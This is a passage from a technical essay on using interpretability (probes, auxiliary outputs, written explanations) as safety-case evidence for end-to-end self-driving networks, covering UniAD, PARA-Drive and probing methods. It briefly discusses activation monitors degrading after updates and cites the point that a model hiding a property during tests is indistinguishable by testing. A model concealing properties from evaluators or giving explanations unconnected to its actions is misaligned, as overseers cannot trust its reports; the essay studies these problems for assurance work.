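The safety argument determines the required error rate. In the invented pedestrian budget, detection may fail in at most 5 of 100,000 encounters. An AUROC can't show that a probe meets this limit, because it summarises performance over all thresholds and the car uses only one. Accuracy can hide errors too. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, and found that accuracy figures understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Khatri reasonably calls the probes stable, but a team with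 a limit of 5 in 100,000 would have to count the individual changes.

Salay and colleagues feared that retraining could rearrange a network's insides arbitrarily. Measurements on language models give a milder picture:

- *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning degraded existing probes, but that probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss.
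- In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted before reinforcement learning on a coding task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.
- *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 8 to 10 AUROC points after small fine-tuning updates to a 3-billion-parameter model, and no comparable loss from lower numerical precision alone.
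- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes can carry over to a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning.

The information mostly survives, even where the old probe reads it badly. But all these updates start from existing weights, and a driving network retrained from scratch would be a harder test. A probe can also fail less visibly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes updates after which a refitted probe's AUROC typically moved by no more than 0.01, while the old threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. After every update, a team would at least have to refit the probe, reset its threshold and measure its errors again. This takes fairly little work if the team replays labelled recordings through the new network, but it would also have to repeat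 the interventions that showed the network uses the information.

### Completeness

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires any argument that splits a claim into smaller ones to include a "side-claim" that the smaller claims together are enough to support the original. If the split is by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that the team has identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination.

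A modular car's design lists the parts over which a safety argument can be split, but researchers who study an end-to-end network have only a list of the features they happen to have found. The claim "The model has registered the pedestrian" doesn't cover forecasting or the choice of trajectory. Further findings might fill those gaps, but the team would still have to argue that nothing else in the network, such as an unlabelled feature that suppresses braking near bus stops, can override the features it has found.

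That is a claim of absence, which is hard to support by testing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during tests produces the same test results as a model without it. The same problem can arise in a driving network that hides nothing, because the bus-stop feature could stay inactive through every test. Seth and Sankarapu consider interpretability necessary for the most serious claims of absence about AI, but not yet mature enough to support them on its own.

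### Weight of evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 separates claims about something measured, such as "the probe fires in 99% of encounters," from claims about something useful, such as "the model has registered the pedestrian." The step from the measured claim to the useful one needs its own justification, which should include the evidence about what the probe's firing means.

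To judge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C, they suggest, among other measures, one that Good and Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Its logarithm is positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when the evidence counts against it, and zero when the evidence is irrelevant. The ratio also equals the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence divided by the odds before, so evidence does not count as stronger just because the claim was already probable.

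*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) applies the idea to a software test. A team has checked its test oracle, the means of judging whether a test result is correct, against the previous version of a system, but some requirements have changed since. The oracle would have passed that check whether or not it handles the changed requirements correctly, so the evidence has no weight unless the team knows more. A probe validated before a model's last update has a similar problem. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to make such comparisons informally, without numbers.

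They also want the team to search for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, each of which could threaten the pedestrian claim. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recorded encounter in which the network missed someone. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the test labels came from a detector that misses the same people the network misses. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, for instance because the probe may be responding to crossings rather than pedestrians.

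A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, though not as false. The team can refute the defeater with further evidence, change the car or the argument to remove the problem, or, if the defeater is minor, openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI misuse and concludes that a safety case has failed if a significant doubt remains. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the system version and the events that should reopen it. The next software update should reopen a defeater about a probe.

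### A probe in 10,000 encounters

In this invented example, a car encounters a pedestrian 10,000 times and should yield every time. A probe is used to read whether the network has detected the pedestrian.

| | Car yields | Car does not yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fires | 9,750 | 150 | 9,900 |
| Probe is silent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The probe fires in 9,900 of 10,000 encounters, or 99%, which would look impressive in a safety case. But it also fires in 150 of the 200 encounters where the car fails to yield, or 75%. The overall chance of failure is 2%. It is about 1.5% when the probe fires (150 in 9,900) and 50% when it does not (50 in 100).

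Good's measure also shows that the probe can be useful for warning of a failure to yield while providing little evidence that the car will yield. The probe fires in 99.5% of the encounters where the car yields and in 75% of those where it doesn't, so firing has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 as evidence that the car will yield, and the base-10 logarithm is 0.12. The probe stays silent in 25% of failures and 0.51% of successes, so silence has a ratio of 49 as evidence that the car will fail to yield, and the logarithm is 1.69.

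Half of the alarm's warnings are right, which is good when only 1 encounter in 50 ends in failure. But it misses three-quarters of the failures, so even if the car stopped safely after every warning, the overall failure rate would fall only from 2% to 1.5%.

The table doesn't show what went wrong in the other 150 failures. The network may have detected the pedestrian and then forecast or planned badly, or the probe may have responded to a crossing while the network failed to detect the person. Retraining the network to detect pedestrians better would help only in the second case.

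### Four uses of a finding

How much a finding must show depends on how the safety team uses it. A finding used as a premise in the safety argument must meet all six conditions, because the claims above it depend on it being true.

A sound premise could be very valuable, because good prior evidence reduces the testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if engineers are 95% confident that conventional software has no critical faults, *n* hours of testing without failure support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more failure-free hours. However, they base that confidence on near-complete understanding of how a system works, and a handful of labelled features provides far less.

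An outside assessor must also be able to check the premise. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, and reproducing a probe's result requires access to the model's activations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists reproducibility, independence, coverage, recency and representativeness as criteria for evidence. These criteria are sensible, but evidence from a probe could meet all five even if the planner didn't use the signal the probe reads.

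A run-time alarm does not need proof that the model uses the signal it monitors. It has to predict failures early enough, at a fixed threshold and with a tolerable number of false alarms, so range, error rate and updates matter as much as they do for a premise. There must also be a safe response to the alarm. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover a monitor's recovery actions separately in their argument templates for autonomous systems.

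Another problem with using the pedestrian probe as an alarm is that it also detects nothing on an empty road. A lack of detection is a warning only if something else, such as a separate checker with its own sensors, has found a pedestrian. The alarm should also outperform simpler ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, includes for comparison an alarm that reads no activations. It feeds the model slightly altered copies of a camera image and measures how much the proposed actions differ.

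A finding needs much less breadth to help identify and remove a defeater. Suppose a researcher finds that the network's braking depends on a feature for zebra crossings. Engineers can erase the crossings from some test images and confirm that the car stops yielding. They then add training examples without crossings, retrain the network, and repeat the test. The researcher must be right about what the feature represents and how the network uses it in those scenes, but nobody needs to know the finding's error rate across the whole operational design domain. Because retraining may have moved the feature, engineers should use the car's behaviour as evidence that the fault is gone. Fixing the fault removes one reason to doubt the safety argument, though other shortcuts may remain.

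A finding used as a debugging aid can be partly wrong. If a mislabelled feature leads engineers to a useful batch of failures, later tests determine whether the fix works, and the label never enters the safety case. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by the concrete decisions it makes possible, which suits this use. Interpretability should again be compared with simpler methods, such as sorting failures by weather and location. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested, and asks whether other methods could do the same safety tasks equally well.

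### Do component tests meet the conditions?

A developer of end-to-end cars could object, largely correctly, that no pedestrian detector has met all six conditions either. Detection scores per image don't give an error rate per encounter, and a new detector needs new tests. Chen and colleagues stress that a self-driving car's operating domain is too large for exhaustive testing, which applies to detectors as much as to probes. Completeness is also unproven in a modular car. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim for a split by components too.

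It would be unfair to reject an internal finding for imperfect coverage while accepting a detector tested on the same roads. Both should have to meet the same numerical targets.

A strictly modular design provides most of what is needed to show what an internal variable means and how the car uses it. The specification says what an entry in the list of pedestrians means, and testers can compare each entry with a label. If the planner receives information about pedestrians only through that list, they can affect its trajectory only through the list, and engineers can edit the list to see how the trajectory changes. In an end-to-end network, researchers have to establish by experiment what an internal variable means and how it affects the trajectory, and they have to repeat the experiments after updates.

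## Auxiliary outputs: maps, detected objects and written reasons

Developers can train an end-to-end network to produce something like the modular car's list of pedestrians. Along with its trajectory, the network then outputs boxes around road users, a map of the lanes or a sentence explaining the manoeuvre, and a test team can compare each of these with labels. The labels largely determine what each output means, but they don't show whether the trajectory depends on it. That dependence varies a lot between designs.

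### Training one network on several tasks

An auxiliary output needs only a small addition to the network. In many driving models, the first layers turn the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid, a map-like array centred on the car. Each cell holds a list of learned numbers. Smaller networks called heads take this grid as input. One head might mark the lanes, another might draw boxes around vehicles, and another produces the trajectory.

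Each head has a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

L = w₁ · L_plan + w₂ · L_map + w₃ · L_boxes + …

If the heads run in parallel, backpropagation adjusts the map head to reduce the map loss and the shared layers to reduce the total loss. The grid therefore comes to hold enough information to draw a map, but the planning head learns to use that information only where doing so reduces the planning loss.

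The best-known example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a turning point because it designed detection, mapping and forecasting around the needs of the planner instead of treating each as a goal of its own. Hu and colleagues first train the tracking and mapping heads for 6 passes through the data, then all five tasks together for 20. The five task losses are added with equal weight, but each weights its own terms. The planning loss gives weight 1 to the distance from the human driver's path and weight 2.5 to overlap with other road users. To penalise near misses, it also counts the overlap with the car enlarged by half a metre and by a metre, at lower weights.

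### UniAD: tasks in a chain

UniAD's heads feed into one another. The tracking head summarises each nearby road user as a query, a list of 256 learned numbers, and the map head does the same for lane lines and crossings. The motion head takes both sets of queries and forecasts each road user's path, with one query reserved for the car itself. An occupancy head predicts which cells of the grid will be occupied over the next two seconds. The planner combines the car's own query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), uses the grid again, and outputs six positions for the car over the next three seconds.

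The planner receives the car's query and the grid, and not the boxes or lane lines that a person can read. One readable quantity does enter the plan, but only after the network has proposed a path τ̂. A separate optimisation step then looks for a path τ that minimises

‖τ − τ̂‖ + 5 · Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

Here Oₜ is the predicted occupancy at time *t*, and D grows as the path comes closer to occupied cells. The first term keeps the path near the proposal and the second pushes it away from other road users.

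Hu and colleagues tested the design on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 short recorded drives, mostly from Boston and Singapore. They scored the plans by their distance from the human driver's path and by how often a car following them would overlap another road user's recorded position.

| Tasks trained along with planning | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
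| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting, in a chain | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same plus occupancy, in a chain | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All of them, as separate heads | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

The extra tasks improved the plans only when the heads fed into one another. When the heads were separate, the plans were slightly worse than with no extra tasks. This is decent evidence that the planner benefits from what the earlier heads compute. It is little evidence about any particular scene, because leaving a task out of training produces a different network, and the comparison is between averages.

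One of Hu and colleagues' own examples shows how loosely the plan and the readable outputs can be connected. The tracking head missed a fast vehicle approaching an intersection in one frame and a stationary car in two, yet the planner's attention fell strongly on both vehicles. They count this as robustness, which is fair. An end-to-end network can pick up cues that a list of boxes would discard, such as the headlights of a hidden car reflecting off other objects, an example from Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*. But it means that a gap in UniAD's list of objects doesn't show that the planner lacked the object. A correct entry doesn't show that the planner took account of it either. (Attention weights indicate where in the grid the planner drew its numbers from, not whether those numbers changed the path.)

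The occupancy step is the part of UniAD that most resembles a module's interface, and the evidence on whether it makes plans safer is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also found that it reduced collisions with other road users, from 0.62% to 0.51%, but that it raised the rate at which planned paths crossed the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%. The occupancy grid contains road users but not kerbs, so the optimiser steers around cars without any penalty for leaving the road.

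A third team, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), got the opposite result on collisions. In *PARA-Drive*, they removed the step and UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. They noticed that the step often produced zigzag paths when several objects were nearby. The teams counted collisions differently, with finer or coarser grids and with or without pedestrians, so it's unclear whether the step reduces even the collisions it targets.

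### PARA-Drive: tasks side by side

Weng and colleagues then removed or added UniAD's other connections one at a time. In their final design, the map, motion and occupancy heads and the planner all take the grid as input in parallel. The planner also receives the navigation command and, optionally, the car's own recent motion, but no output from the other heads.

Nothing the other heads compute reaches the planner, so engineers can switch them off after training without changing the plan. Doing so makes PARA-Drive 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues suggest running the heads only when someone needs them for a display or a safety check. PARA-Drive's plans were also better than UniAD's. Under a common scoring method, its collision rate was 0.17% against 0.40%, and 0.8% of its planned positions were in the wrong lane against 1.7%.

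The map on the display therefore has no effect on the trajectory, although training the map head does. When Weng and colleagues trained a parallel version without mapping, the share of positions in the wrong lane rose from 1.2% to 3.0%, while collisions and the distance from the human path improved slightly. Leaving out occupancy raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%. Training the map head evidently put lane information into the shared grid, and the planner learned to use some of it. A safety case could cite this as evidence that the planner uses lane information in general, but an accurate lane on the display wouldn't be evidence that the car is following that lane.

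Another of their experiments shows how much worse the planner performs when it has to depend on readable outputs. They removed the planner's access to the grid and gave it only the navigation command and the output of one other head, either in readable form or as queries.

| Head that informs the planner | Readable output: collisions, distance | Queries: collisions, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Motion (boxes) | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
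| Map | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

With the readable outputs, collisions were five to seven times as common. The comparison somewhat understates what readable interfaces can do, because in each row the planner receives only one kind of information, and nobody could drive well with only a map or only the positions of other cars. A planner that received all three kinds might do much better, and modular cars do drive using readable lists. Still, the result helps explain why developers who compete on these benchmarks pass queries between stages.

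Giving the planner both the learned grid and a readable output doesn't solve the problem. Adding the readable map or occupancy output to the learned grid barely changed the collision rate, which was 0.12% with the map, 0.14% with occupancy and 0.13% with neither. A planner with two sources for the same facts can use either, and a test team can't tell which it uses from the accuracy of the readable one.

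### Planning on a readable grid

Some designs require the planner to use an intermediate output that people can read. Weng and colleagues describe P3 and ST-P3 as planning from a predicted occupancy grid. Such a planner typically adds up the costs of the cells each candidate trajectory passes through, then picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost. Hu and colleagues explain that recent models of this type combine the predicted occupancy with hand-written penalties.

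When a planner uses a predicted occupancy grid to choose a trajectory, the team can derive a safety requirement for the grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest penalty, which is 100 times the highest probability of occupancy along it, plus 4 if the car has to brake. The car approaches a crossing, and the grid gives a 10% probability that a pedestrian will be in the cell ahead. Continuing has a penalty of 10 and braking has a penalty of 4, so the car brakes. If the probability were 2%, continuing would have a penalty of 2 and the car would drive on. The two penalties are equal at 4%, so the team can require the network that produces the grid to give a probability above 4% to any cell a pedestrian will occupy. Testers can check that against labelled recordings, much as they would check a detector. They can also add a pedestrian to the grid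 by hand and confirm that the car brakes. In PARA-Drive the same edit would have no effect, because the planner doesn't use the edited output.

This restores something close to the detection and planning claims of the pedestrian budget, provided the planner has no other access to the images. It also brings back the usual weaknesses of a hand-made interface. Hu and colleagues object that these planners rely heavily on hand-tuned costs and on which candidate trajectories the designers sample. If none of the candidates avoids the pedestrian, the planner can't choose a safe trajectory, even with a perfect grid.

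A cost map isn't necessarily an interface of this kind. The NMP planner learns its costs directly and predicts road users' movements separately, and Hu and colleagues warn that the two can be inconsistent. The cost map could then show a clear road where the detection output shows a cyclist, and the car would follow the cost map.

It is hard to say how much driving quality these designs give up. Hu and colleagues report that UniAD's paths were half as far from the human driver's path as ST-P3's and had fewer than half as many collisions. Li and colleagues later found that ST-P3's published code trained and evaluated the model on recorded trajectories that were partly incorrect, so that comparison is unreliable.

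### High scores from the car's own motion

All the scores so far come from open-loop tests on nuScenes, and a model can do well on these without any cameras. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a very small network, AD-MLP, on 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its speed, its acceleration and the navigation command. The command is taken from the recording, and is "left" if the human driver moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. AD-MLP's plans were on average 0.29 m from the human path, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a model from the same year with object and map heads, and 1.03 m for UniAD.

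Weng and colleagues found two faults in this comparison. The figures for AD-MLP and VAD averaged in the small errors from the first moments of each plan, while UniAD's did not. The released version of AD-MLP was also trained on data that leaked the correct answers. When they rebuilt AD-MLP without the leak and scored all the models the same way, it still came within 0.56 m of the human path, matching PARA-Drive and beating VAD (0.78 m) and UniAD (0.83 m).

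The main explanation is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, by Li and colleagues' calculation, so continuing as before is usually correct. A rule that holds the current speed and direction has an error of 0.83 m on their measure. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy and offer it only as a criticism of the benchmark.

In the more important experiment for auxiliary outputs, Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. The scores of the detection and map heads fell from 45.5 and 47.0 to zero, but the average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they kept the original images and halved the speed that VAD received as input, the distance rose to 3.19 m, while the detection and map scores didn't change.

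On normal images, VAD scores respectably on its map and well on its plan, but you can't tell from either score that the plan hardly needed the cameras. An accurate map head shows that the network can extract a map from the images, but the planner may not have used the map, or even the images. VAD's cameras did make some difference, because with blank images the collision rate three seconds ahead rose from 0.67% to 1.21% and more paths crossed the edge of the road. Such cases are too rare to change the average distance much.

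Models gain much less from this shortcut on later benchmarks. Weng and colleagues added measures of whether the plan stays on the road and in its lane, and separately scored 686 frames with turns and lane changes. On those frames, AD-MLP had a collision rate of 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive. *DriveE2E* (2025) tests models closed-loop in simulations built from real traffic, where AD-MLP had a success rate of only 1%. AD-MLP also had the highest open-loop error there, because the scenes are more varied than those in nuScenes. Some newer papers report closed-loop results as well as nuScenes scores, as *DriveTransformer* (Jia, 2025) does with Bench2Drive.

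A model that does well on these tests almost certainly uses its cameras, but the tests measure how well it drives, not how information reached its planner. PARA-Drive would get the same closed-loop score if its map head produced nonsense, as long as the shared grid stayed the same.

### Models that write down their reasons

Vision-language-action models generate text about the scene as well as a trajectory. The text takes several forms:

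- DriveLM, as Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CausalDriveBench*, arranges questions and answers about a scene in a graph that covers perception, prediction and planning.
- Hint-AD adds a language model to an existing driving network and aligns its captions with the network's internal representation, according to Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*.
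- Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 writes a single sentence that links a decision to its cause, for example slowing down because of speed bumps ahead. A second network then generates the trajectory, using the output of the part that wrote the sentence.

Like a map, the text can be an intermediate step in producing the trajectory or a separate output alongside it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce both from the same visual features, without making the trajectory explicitly depend on the text. The text may then be a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how the network produced the trajectory.

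Generating the explanation before the path doesn't guarantee that the path depends on it. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce a reference explanation for each recorded scene, then to predict the recorded path from the images and that explanation. In good training data, the explanation and the path always agree because they describe the same manoeuvre. If the images and the car's own speed are enough to predict the path, the model gains little from also using the explanation.

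Reinforcement learning could add a reward for agreement between the written decision and the trajectory. A program would sort each into a class, such as "stop" or "keep speed", and reward a match. This would discourage a model from writing "stop" and driving on. But a model that computed its path from the images and then described it accurately would get the full reward without using the description. To rule that out, training would have to include cases where only the text determines the right path, such as one scene paired with several instructions.

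Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that the usual evaluations compare a model's text with reference answers and, separately, its trajectory with the recorded one. These evaluations don't measure whether the text and the trajectory agree, so a model can score well on both without any connection between them.

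### Changing the text or the scene

Recent studies have intervened on models to test the connection between their written reasoning and their trajectories. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) added a small sideways offset to the text input that accompanies the camera images. The model's written reasoning stayed correct (keep accelerating, steer slightly), but its trajectory veered off dangerously. In another scene, where the car should have stayed still, the altered input alone made the model plan to move. This looks similar to VAD's reliance on its speed input, except that this model also gave a correct explanation.

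Manalu and colleagues edited the written reasoning of four existing models: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. After each model wrote its explanation, they changed the text and had the model produce a trajectory from the new version, with everything else fixed. Some edits reversed the stated decision, such as changing "nudge left" for a stopped truck to "nudge right". Others swapped in the decision from a different scene, replaced the words with meaningless filler, or deleted them.

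Any change of wording can shift the output of such a model a little. They therefore also paraphrased each explanation without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = (shift in trajectory after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase)

The remaining shift, which is due to the meaning of the words, was small compared with the shift from blanking the cameras. This held on both benchmarks and across the different designs, including AutoVLA, which generates its trajectory as a direct continuation of its text and so has the edited words among its inputs.

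A developer could argue that a small effect may partly reflect robustness to false statements. If the cameras show a truck on the right and the text reads "nudge right", a sensible driver would trust the cameras. This robustness would be good in a car, but it wouldn't help the safety argument, because a planner that overrides a wrong explanation isn't basing its decision on that explanation.

In a second test, Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as its reason and erased it, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera frame. The model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path. The researchers did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. This test avoids the conflict between text and cameras, and it can expose a model that revises its explanation but not its path, or the reverse. Manalu and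 colleagues conclude from both tests that the models' reasons and driving are weakly coupled, and that the shortcomings differ between models.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on a benchmark with 7,285 questions about what causes the car's behaviour and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing, and four of the thirteen did worse than guessing. Accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with accuracy on the trajectories. When told that the scene was different, most models either overreacted or planned the same path as before.

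With so few models, only a strong correlation would have been detectable. The reference trajectories are also synthetic, because there is no recording of a human driving in the altered scene. The result is mainly a reason not to treat good answers about a scene as evidence of good driving in it.

### What the outputs mean and what they leave out

The developers decide in advance what a box or a lane line stands for, so errors in the map and object heads' outputs are clearly identifiable. But UniAD's measured accuracy is far too low for the invented pedestrian budget, which allowed 5 misses in 100,000 encounters. Its tracking head had a recall of 46.7%, and its predicted pedestrian crossings overlapped the true ones by only 13.8% of their combined area. UniAD is a camera-only research model from 2023, and a commercial system should do far better, but its miss rate would need to be several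 orders of magnitude lower than UniAD's to meet that budget.

A head also covers only what its labels cover. UniAD's original evaluation left pedestrians out of the collision count. When Weng and colleagues included them, the measured collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.40%. A safety case that cited the original figure would have omitted the collisions that the pedestrian claim is about, which were most of the total.

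Written reasons are weaker on both counts, because a sentence has no agreed unit of error and usually names one cause and omits everything else in view. In one of Manalu and colleagues' examples, the explanation is that the car keeps its lane because no critical road user needs attention. That rules out any such road user in the whole scene, but it gives a tester no list of what the model considered.

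Chembu and colleagues offer a partial remedy by sorting visible objects into three classes. An object is active if removing it would change what the car is doing, dormant if it could become active within half a second by a single move of its own, and a distractor otherwise. Testers could then mark an explanation wrong if it cites a distractor, such as a parked van. But an explanation of the car's present behaviour can correctly leave out a dormant object, such as a pedestrian waiting at the crossing, even though the safety team needs to know about her.

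Outputs that the planner doesn't use can still serve as a check on it. A separate program could reject any trajectory that passes through a pedestrian in the predicted occupancy, regardless of how the planner produced it. This check is limited because the heads and the planner share their cameras and first layers. When Li and colleagues blanked VAD's images, the model still produced plausible paths but its detection score fell to zero, so a checker that relied on the detection head would have had no correct detections to compare with those paths.

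## Probes: reading a model's internal state

Training a map head also changes layers that the planner uses. A probe doesn't change how the car drives, because researchers fit it to the activations of a finished network. They can do this for any property they can label, so a probe is the easiest way to try to supply the missing detection claim. But nobody trained the network to represent that property, so a high probe score has several possible explanations, only one of which is that the network detected the pedestrian.

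### Fitting and testing a probe

A team building a pedestrian probe for the end-to-end car would go through five steps:

1. Choose a layer. A middle layer is the usual starting point, and the team can try several.
2. Run recorded drives through the network and save the layer's activations for each frame as a list of numbers **x**. Label each frame *y* = 1 if a pedestrian is near the car's path and *y* = 0 if not. The labels must come from somewhere other than the network, such as human annotators or lidar.
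3. Fit a linear map from activations to a probability, p = σ(**w**·**x** + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means finding the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise the total of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training frames.
4. Choose a threshold τ on separate drives. The probe fires when p > τ.
5. Count the errors on drives that played no part in the earlier steps.

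The threshold depends on which errors matter most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and false alarms annoy users. A team that wants to claim the network registers pedestrians would first have to decide how heavily to weight a wrong "yes" from the probe, because that error makes the claim false.

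In step 5, the team has to assign whole drives to either training or testing. Shuffling all the frames and setting aside a fifth for testing is an easy mistake to make. Frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so nearly every test frame would have a close neighbour in the training set showing the same woman at the same kerb, and the probe could score well by recognising the scene.

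Even separate drives can pass through the same places. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that 89.6% of test samples in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving models, lay within 4 metres of a training sample. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) had found similar overlap in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, and proposed splits that keep training and test locations apart. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that models that draw road maps from camera images scored much lower on the new splits. The same overlap can mislead tests of a pedestrian probe, because if one junction is always crowded, a probe that only recognises the junction will appear to detect people.

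### Control tasks

Most doubts about probes come from research on language models in 2019 and 2020. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task by itself, as long as the activations still identify the input. A high score might then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed.

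They tested this on ELMo, a language model of the time, with probes that labelled each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training had not involved these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

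| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

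For the pedestrian probe, a team could give each junction a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If the test drives visit only new junctions, this control probe should do no better than chance. A higher score would mean that some places appear in both the training and test drives.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the method to language models that reason in steps, where a probe can score well just by recognising how early in the reasoning a state occurs. To test for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

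The random tags in a control task depend only on the word, and activations contain the word, so a probe can learn the tags from them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) made this point after its own probing method reached 74.5% on random tags. This contradicts the usual reading of selectivity, which assumes that activations can't contain random labels. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the real property is missing.

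High selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the property either, because the property may already have been easy to read from the input. Jeon and colleagues allowed for this in their study of driving models that receive vehicle positions. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would be in one to four seconds later, using either the model's activations or the raw input. In the models that learned by imitation, the activations had the clearest advantage over the raw input for vehicles going straight, and a much smaller one for vehicles turning or reversing. A network that takes camera images needs a different baseline, such as probes on the same network's activations before training, because a linear probe can read almost nothing from raw pixels.

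### Information that the network does not use

Even if the probe passes these tests and the activations do encode the pedestrian, the planner may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that probes can read information a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data included only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still read tense from one model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

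Most of that information came from the word representations the models started with. When the models started from random representations, both figures fell to about 63%, still above chance. In a second experiment with strings of letters, the researchers inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. A large driving network may well retain a lot of irrelevant information.

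Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and removed the information to see whether the model missed it. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the direction it used. For a single direction **w**, the edited activations are

**x**′ = **x** − (**w**·**x** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

so that **w**·**x**′ = 0 and the probe has nothing left to read. Other directions may carry the same property, so they trained a new probe on the edited activations, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they measured how well the model, BERT, could still predict words. Deleting directions does damage whatever they represent, so they also deleted an equal number of random ones.

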